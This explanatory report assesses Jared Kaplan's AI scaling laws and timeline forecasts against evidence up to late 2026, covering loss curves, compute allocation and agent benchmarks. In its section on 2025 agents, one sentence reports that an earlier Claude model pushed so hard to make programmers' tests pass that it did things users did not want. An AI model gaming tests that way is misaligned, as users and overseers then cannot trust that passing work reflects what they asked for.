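# Jared Kaplan's forecasts on AI scaling and timelines, and how they have held up

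## Who Jared Kaplan is and what the 2020 scaling laws said

Jared Kaplan is an American theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and is its chief science officer. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 2009, became a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University in 2012, and worked mainly on quantum gravity. He spent the first 15 years of his career in physics, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. He turned to AI around 2018, joined OpenAI in 2019, and left with six colleagues in January 2021 to start Anthropic. In October 2024 the company also put him in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules for testing a model's dangers before release. He stands to gain a great deal of money from AI progress. He held 242,351,170 shares, about 1.4% of Anthropic, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported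 by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. After the shares began trading in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion on paper, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledge is not legally binding.

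Kaplan's forecasts rest on three claims: that making AI models bigger, with more data and computing, improves them predictably; that this trend leads to human-level AI within years; and that people will soon have to decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves. In Kaplan (2023), *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, prepared for the US Senate, he compared the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions. The first claim is the oldest and most exact, and comes from a paper he co-led at OpenAI in January 2020, a year before Anthropic existed.

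### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that uses a long chain of multiplications and simple non-linear steps to predict what comes next in a text. The adjustable numbers in the chain are its parameters, and the number of parameters, N, is the model's size. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, the slides for a 2024 talk, Kaplan calls all this "just curve fitting" with a very general function. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

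In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The loss is the model's average error. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, measured in nats. A loss of 2.7 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 7%, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because nobody could predict every next word of real text.

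Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token the model processes, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The 2020 paper counts compute in petaflop-days, or PF-days. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which is what a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in a day.

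Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. In the version on Kaplan's slides, developers collect human judgments of the model's answers, or have an AI judge them against a written list of principles. They use these judgments to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers can also reward a model for completing tasks. The 2020 formulas cover only pretraining, which matters when judging later claims that scaling "worked" or "stopped".

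### The experiments and the three laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and shapes on different amounts of data, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Nearly all were Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. The training text came from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates on about half a million tokens each, so a model trained on the full collection went through it roughly six times. A run of that length takes about 14 petaflop-days of computation for the largest model.

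A network's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size, data and compute had a large effect, and the loss followed a power law in each. Multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

| Limiting factor | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of ten times as much |
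|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Data in tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute in PF-days (C) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Each law holds only when no other factor limits performance. The parameter law assumes plenty of data and nearly complete training, the data law assumes a large model, and the compute law assumes ample data and the best model size for the budget. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

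Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.050, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The next factor of ten takes 11% off what is left, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the returns to size and data as diminishing, a few percent for each doubling. But the returns were regular, so a laboratory could train small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it.

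The data law had less evidence behind it than the other two. The trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data, and the data law came from a single network design trained on portions of one collection. No one knew why the lines were straight, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called the reason unclear, but credited the 2020 paper with the first systematic study of the pattern in language models. Others had seen hints of it by 2017.

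### How to spend a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. The paper recommended heavily favouring size. It found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute should go into a model with about 5.4 times the parameters, trained on 1.9 times the tokens. By the paper's fit, 1 PF-day suits a model of 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Over a billion-fold increase in compute, the model would grow almost four million times larger and the data about 270 times.

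This appears to conflict with the table above, where extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* also notes the apparent contradiction. The data law describes a model trained on a limited dataset until it stops improving. The rule for allocating compute assumes fresh text and comes from a different formula, which adds two terms to get the loss. One depends on model size and shrinks slowly, with an exponent of 0.077. The other depends on the number of training updates and shrinks much faster, with an exponent of 0.76. After a moderate amount of training, more updates therefore lower the loss only a little, and extra compute is better used on a bigger model.

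At the best split, training therefore stops early, while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with the more usual practice of training to within 2% of that level, this method needs a model 2.7 times larger but 65% less compute to reach the same loss. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

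A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute than one of the ideal size. A wrong exponent matters more because the error grows with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the rule for ideal size in 2022.

### The predicted breaking point

The team found no sign that the lines were flattening, but they knew this had to happen eventually because real text is never fully predictable. They also noticed that their own formulas implied a limit to how far the trend could continue.

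The problem comes from combining the compute law with the spending rule. If data grows only as C^0.27, then the data law sets a floor under the loss, and that floor sinks slowly, at roughly C^-0.03 (0.27 times 0.095, rounded up). The compute law has the loss falling faster, as C^-0.050. A curve that starts higher and falls faster must at some point meet the slower one. Putting the paper's constants into the two formulas gives these values, in nats per token:

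| Training compute (PF-days) | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10^4 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 10^6 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

At a million PF-days, the compute law gives a loss of 1.33, but a model trained on so little text could not get below 1.49, so the two predictions contradict each other. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the predictions cross near 10^4 PF-days, at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, and concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

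They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The two curves have such similar slopes that a small change in one moves the crossing a long way. Elsewhere in the paper they gave a slightly different estimate of the data that efficient training uses, 4 × 10^10 tokens times C^0.26, which puts the crossing at about 10^5 PF-days.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also conjectures that the two fitted lines may cross at the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in written language, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the unpredictability of text itself. The arithmetic cannot settle this, because the lines become incompatible far outside the range of the experiments, and a slightly wrong exponent would produce the same result as a real limit on learning from text.

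Developers have since passed the predicted point, which is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In his 2024 slides, Kaplan put the largest training runs at around 10^25 FLOP, or about 116,000 PF-days. That is slightly above the upper end of the paper's margin of error, so the forecast can now be checked.

### What the paper did not forecast

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* contains no dates and makes no prediction about human-level AI. Its formulas give the loss for a certain amount of compute, but do not predict how much compute anyone would buy or when. The paper also does not link any particular loss to a specific ability. The authors left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful language tasks. They compared the situation to economic growth, where the total rises smoothly but does not show which inventions are coming. They did expect larger models to keep performing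 better.

Predicting a date for human-level AI from the 2020 scaling laws requires two more premises, one about how fast compute will grow and one about which abilities come with a lower loss. Kaplan supplied both later, in talks and interviews. Either premise could be wrong even if the scaling laws hold.

### How to score the forecasts

A forecast counts as confirmed if we have reached its date or scale and the predicted thing happened, and as wrong if it did not happen. It counts as revised if Kaplan changed it himself, or if later work kept the general idea but replaced the numbers. A forecast dated after December 2026 counts as not yet due, whatever the early signs.

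Some of Kaplan's terms are too loose to test cleanly, so it is fairest to read them as he used them. The main one is "human level", for which he has given no formal test. On his 2024 slides it means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including, eventually, science. On the same slides, he said he was not claiming that AI works like a human mind, that it learns as efficiently as one, or that robotics is easy. He thought AI needed perhaps a thousand times more experience than a person, but that this was irrelevant to its impact, and he guessed that nursing might be among the last jobs to be automated. If AI still could not do ordinary office work by his date, that would be evidence against him, but slow progress in robotics would not be.

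## Did the scaling laws hold? Tests from GPT-3 to 2026

The first large test came within months, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The run took 3,640 PF-days, about 260 times the compute of a standard run with the largest model in the scaling paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) compared GPT-3's loss with the losses of seven smaller models and found that the compute trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. For GPT-3's compute, the scaling paper's formula gives a loss of about 1.76 nats, and the line Brown and colleagues fitted to their own models gives 1.73. Kaplan co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so this was not an independent check.

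The scaling paper had left open whether a lower loss would bring useful abilities. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and it got almost every two-digit addition right. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half right. The scaling laws predicted GPT-3's loss well, but no one could have predicted the jump in arithmetic from them.

OpenAI set itself a harder test with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff accurately forecast the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code shortly after training began. They did this by fitting a curve to smaller models, some of which used a ten-thousandth of the compute. Unlike the 2020 formulas, the curve added a constant to the power law to represent the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

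### Past the predicted breakdown point

Kaplan's 2024 figure for the largest training runs, about 10^25 FLOP or 116,000 PF-days, is 12 times the compute at which the 2020 formulas begin to contradict each other. Meta published exact numbers for a larger run, Llama 3.1. That model had 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 44 times that point.

Developers avoided the conflict between the 2020 paper's data and compute laws by using far more data than the paper recommended. Under the paper's rule, data grows with compute C only as C^0.27, which gives about 0.47 trillion tokens at 10^25 FLOP. With that much data, the data law puts the lowest possible loss at 1.57 nats, above the 1.48 that the compute law predicts. Spending the same compute on a smaller model and 5.8 trillion tokens lowers that minimum to 1.24, which removes the conflict. If data grows as C^0.5, the minimum falls almost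 as fast as the compute law's prediction, and the two would not meet at any affordable budget.

The paper was right that its formulas could not all hold at that scale, and the formula that failed was the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The paper's suggestion that Transformers might have extracted all the reliable information in text by then looks wrong, because the losses of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still falling in November 2026.

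### Why the spending rule was wrong

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute (C) between model size and data, and each time found that the two should grow about equally, roughly as C^0.5. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, it would be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much text.

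DeepMind then tested this on a full-size model. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher, and was much cheaper to run. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, puts Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap widely, so the direct comparison at equal compute is better evidence.

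Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, had skewed the 2020 results. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen. A short run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 method may have underestimated the benefit of training small models on moderate amounts of data.

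Two papers in 2024 found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song mostly blamed the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the table that turns each vocabulary entry into numbers. That table makes up most of a very small model, so leaving it out makes size appear to grow much faster than it does. With the 2020 paper's 50,257-entry vocabulary, a network 768 units wide with 12 layers has about 108 times as many parameters as one 128 wide with 4 layers if the table is left out, but only 17 times as many if it is included. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and the 2020 way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

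Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result by training models themselves, then corrected one thing at a time. They identified three causes:

- The 2020 compute count left out the network's last layer, which is a large share of the work in a small model.
- Every run used the same warm-up, a period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually. It was too long for small models, which therefore seemed to need more data than they did.
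- The training settings suited some sizes better than others.

After they corrected all three, their result agreed closely with Chinchilla's. They also found that the learning-rate schedule Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed was not essential.

In both explanations, the error comes from using small models. Kaplan's team measured a real pattern in its own runs, but part of it came from features that fade as models grow, and the team extrapolated it by many orders of magnitude. There is a predictable best split between model size and data, as the team proposed, but its numbers for that split did not hold up. The spending rule therefore counts as revised, and the claim that big models may matter more than big data as wrong.

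### The "wall" of 2024

In a 2024 talk at CERN, Kaplan described AI progress as "driven predominantly by increasing resource inputs". Doubts about this spread the same year. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that planned AI laws assumed a method that "may be hitting a wall", as companies turned to models that reason at length before they answer.

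Kaplan replied in June 2025 in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk for the start-up investor Y Combinator. Asked what would convince him that scaling had stopped working, he said it would take a lot of evidence, and that he mostly uses the laws to check whether a training run is broken. Over the previous five years, he said, apparent failures of scaling had repeatedly been caused by mistakes in training, such as a poor network design or a problem with numerical precision. He also argued that reinforcement learning (RL) shows regular trends of its own.

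This is a sensible working rule for an engineer, but it makes the claim hard to test, because no result can count against the line if every departure from it is treated as a training mistake. A fair test would need a well-trained model's loss and the amount of compute used to train it, and by 2025 the leading companies published neither number.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, partly supports both sides, because more pretraining still improved performance, but RL improved it more at the time. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, released the previous May, and its pretraining loss was about 3% lower. It scored about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5, with a pretraining loss no better than GPT-4o's.

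### The loss curves of 2026

Two leading developers have now published some of the missing numbers. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he called loss by its other name, log-perplexity. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both men wanted to discuss loss as a basis for limits on AI development, but the data also help show whether pretraining had stalled.

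OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, despite being released almost three years later. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732.

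METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post.

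There are doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens each carry more information, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz noted the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it did not, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be due to the new tokenizer, but that 2024 change would not explain the steep fall among models from 2026. OpenAI also admits that its held-out text is a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely.

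In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) accepted the numbers but suggested a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's new model of March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up and could not continue at that rate for long.

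Anthropic's figures make this explanation more plausible, though they are in different units from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Among the best released models, it fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between April and November 2026, a rate of about 0.022 a year. That is only slightly steeper, though 机器之心 described the 2026 curve as sharply steeper. Including Anthropic's best unreleased model, which reached 0.225 in November, roughly doubles the 2026 rate. Even that is far from a sevenfold acceleration, which suggests that much of OpenAI's jump came from its own circumstances.

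Pretraining did stall at OpenAI, so the critics of 2024 were describing a real problem. The stall did not last, and what happened next fits Kaplan's instinct to look for a fault in the training. The new curves do not show whether the 2020 compute law holds, because they plot loss against date, while the law relates loss to compute. If a company trained no larger models for two years, its curve would be flat even if the law held.

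### Why loss does not settle capability

Kaplan's post included scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The table lists them beside the pretraining losses, with Epoch AI's own scores as an outside check. Epoch AI fixes its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own units) | AECI | Epoch AI's index |
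|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on AECI, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, which could bias comparisons between the companies but cannot explain differences within one company's models. Epoch AI's scores also follow the same order.

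The gap comes from what happens after pretraining. RL teaches a model to solve problems and write working code, and reasoning models write out many steps before answering. Pretraining loss measures neither. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A better pretrained model is a better starting point, but developers can then improve it a great deal or very little.

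Improvements in loss and capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that scores had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but its index scores did not speed up to match. To explain the gap, METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

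The 2024 acceleration may be narrower than it looks. Several things changed within a few months, including heavier RL and more computing per answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and suggested that recent RL had not focused on such conditions. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, argued that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's scores did not start rising about twice as fast until late 2025. On that reading, each company got a single boost when it adopted large-scale RL.

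Loss still matters to what a model can do. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But when the data came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Better algorithms or more compute?

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 post that algorithmic progress had been so fast over the past few years that it was the main source of growth in capabilities, and that a model's total training compute had become a much poorer guide to its abilities than its loss. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run.

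Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author in 2020, gave the supporting figure the same day, saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total includes RL, and Vladimir Nesov comments there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the figure may not describe the whole industry. Even so, 10^26 FLOP is ten times Kaplan's 2024 figure for the largest runs.

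An outside estimate is consistent with the direction of his change. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. That is a rough guess, and the categories overlap, since a company that spends ten times as much on RL is using both a newer method and more resources.

Kaplan has reversed his 2024 position on what makes each new model better than the last, so that claim counts as revised. His new account covers "the past few years", which overlaps with the period he was describing at CERN. The 2020 laws can still hold because they describe how results from a fixed method improve with more compute, and a better method shifts the whole trend line.

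The reversal is weaker for AI development as a whole. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and RL. Anthropic's spending fits this. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Researchers found the better algorithms while their compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, and no published figure shows how many they would have found on a fixed budget.

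## When Kaplan expected human-level AI, and the evidence so far

Kaplan's first dated forecasts were cautious. In December 2023, he told the US Senate that AI's impact could start to rival that of the industrial revolution "perhaps in the coming decade", and noted that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong. On June 5, 2024, he gave a talk called "Human Level AI by 2030?" at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the abstract, he called it plausible that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. One slide also mentions AI automating knowledge work in about five years.

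In 2025 Kaplan shortened his forecast for human-level AI from by 2030 to likely within two to three years, according to the summary of an Exponential View podcast episode published on April 1, *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (2025). A week later he gave a talk at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics centre, titled "Human Level AI by 2030", which is compatible with the shorter forecast. In December 2025 he told the Guardian that AI would be capable of most white-collar work in two to three years. The next month he made his boldest forecast, telling Natalie Wolchover of Quanta Magazine for *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026) that there was a 50% chance AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years, writing papers as good as those of the field's leaders "pretty autonomously".

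| Forecast made | What Kaplan expected | Falls due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Impact like that of the industrial revolution could begin | By December 2033 | Not yet due |
| June 2024 | AI automates knowledge work | About mid-2029 | Not yet due |
| June 2024 | AI plausibly better than humans at theoretical physics research | End of the decade | Not yet due |
| January 2025 | Better AI agents during 2025 | December 2025 | Confirmed, most clearly in coding |
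| April 2025 | Human-level AI | Spring 2027 to spring 2028 | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | AI capable of most white-collar work | December 2027 to December 2028 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | 50% chance that AI has mostly replaced theoretical physicists | January 2028 to January 2029 | Not yet due |

Kaplan gave the same interval, two to three years, three times in ten months, so the earliest date it implies moved from spring 2027 to January 2028. Each forecast was for a different milestone, so this is not clearly a delay. But if he still expects human-level AI in two to three years at the start of 2028, he will have revised his April 2025 forecast.

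The physics forecast will be hard to score even after its deadline. Kaplan gave even odds that most theoretical physicists would still have their jobs in 2029, so that outcome would not show that he was wrong.

### The agents of 2025

In January 2025, Kaplan told MIT Technology Review that he expected AI agents to use tools better that year, understand more of the context of a user's work, and give programmers more help. Agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. He also said developers would need to make them safe.

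He was partly describing his own company's plans. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic has moved away from chatbots to focus on complex tasks*, Kaplan said Anthropic had turned away from chatbots at the end of 2024 to concentrate on complex tasks such as research and programming. By June 2025 it had released Claude 4, which could save notes in files to continue jobs too long for its context window, the text a model can take in at once. Kaplan said Claude 4 also followed directions better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had tried so hard to make programmers' tests pass that it did things users did not want.

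Progress was slower outside programming. In May 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that software agents were roughly where he had expected, but that agents were a little worse at computer use than he had expected. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), introduced in October, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on only 2.5% of them.

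Kaplan's forecast still counts as confirmed, because he predicted that agents would improve and they did. It was easy to get right, since he didn't specify a level of performance they had to reach.

### The obstacles he listed in 2024

At CERN, Kaplan went through the remaining technical problems and said he saw "no compelling blockers at all". His argument for 2030 depends on that assessment, because any one of the problems could stop the trend in capabilities. Two and a half years later, we can check whether he was right about some of them.

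**Reasoning** was just about his biggest doubt. He wrote on one slide that general AI systems tend to be worst at reasoning and mathematics, but he thought models could probably overcome this by writing out their intermediate steps. He was right, and the first reasoning models came out three months later. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". That settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and OpenAI's team had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine. That November, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

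**Long-term planning** worried Kaplan less than it worried other people. He expected models to learn it easily by imitating humans, and thought the only real challenge was recognizing and fixing mistakes. Agents can now work through long tasks, so planning has not blocked progress, but mistakes are still a serious weakness. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that models doing research tasks relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

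He called a shortage of training data a real concern, though he did not expect it to stop progress. Language models were training on about 10^13 words at the time, and he estimated that people had put about 10^15 words on the internet. He also expected video to supply far more data than text. New models were still reaching lower losses in late 2026, which so far supports his forecast that progress would continue.

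Kaplan did not think AI had to learn as efficiently as people do to reach human level. This claim cannot be judged until someone builds human-level AI that learns less efficiently than people, or fails to build it because of that inefficiency.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Kaplan gave a more direct argument for his dates in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, his June 2025 talk to Y Combinator. METR had found that AI's time horizon was doubling about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kaplan said that if this trend continued, AI would go from tasks that take people minutes or hours to ones that take days, weeks, months or years. He said millions of AI models working together might eventually do the work of whole organizations, or of the entire scientific community.

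METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had about a 50% chance of completing a task that took a skilled person an hour. Doubling every seven months from February 2025 gives these dates:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Doublings from one hour | Date on the seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 3 | November 2026 |
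| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | March 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | June 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11 | July 2031 |

Progress has been at least this fast. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about five hours, while the trend predicted about two and a half. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

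But the trend alone does not imply Kaplan's dates. At the rate he quoted, AI would reach only week-long tasks by spring 2028, and would complete about half of them. For human-level AI to arrive by then, either task length has to double faster or week-long tasks have to be enough. They could be enough, since people can divide a long project into shorter pieces, but someone has to divide it well and notice when a piece is wrong.

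METR's tasks also come mostly from software, and Kaplan called the horizon "a very imprecise measure". In the same talk, he said software might be a special case because RL works best when a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program. Good jokes, poems and research taste are harder to reward. Much office work is also hard to reward, so a trend in coding may overstate progress there.

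Kaplan thought the remaining steps to human-level AI were "relatively simple". Models needed to know an organization as well as someone who had worked there for years, and to remember their progress on long tasks. They also needed training on more complex work, better ways of judging tasks with no clear right answer, and eventually robotics. He did not estimate how long any of these would take.

### Is AI on course to do most white-collar work?

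The strongest evidence for Kaplan's forecast is the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, up from the best agent's 2.5% thirteen months earlier. That is about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model still fell short of a human professional on more than half the projects, but another year of progress, even at a much slower pace, would take the top score past 50%.

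Freelance projects are easier to hand to an AI than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to ask for and written the instructions. Employees often have to work out what is needed, using knowledge of the organization that Kaplan said models still lacked.

Epoch AI tested models on work closer to a real job in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. The test covers one small research group whose staff do harder work than many office workers, so these failures do not show that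 progress is behind Kaplan's forecast. They do show that a model can have a high average score and still have faults that stop an employer from relying on its work.

Forecasters outside the company have generally expected slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened during the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Part of the gap of about 20 years arises because that milestone is much harder than Kaplan's, which covered most white-collar work. The panel also answered before the Navier-Stokes proof and the latest Remote Labor Index result.

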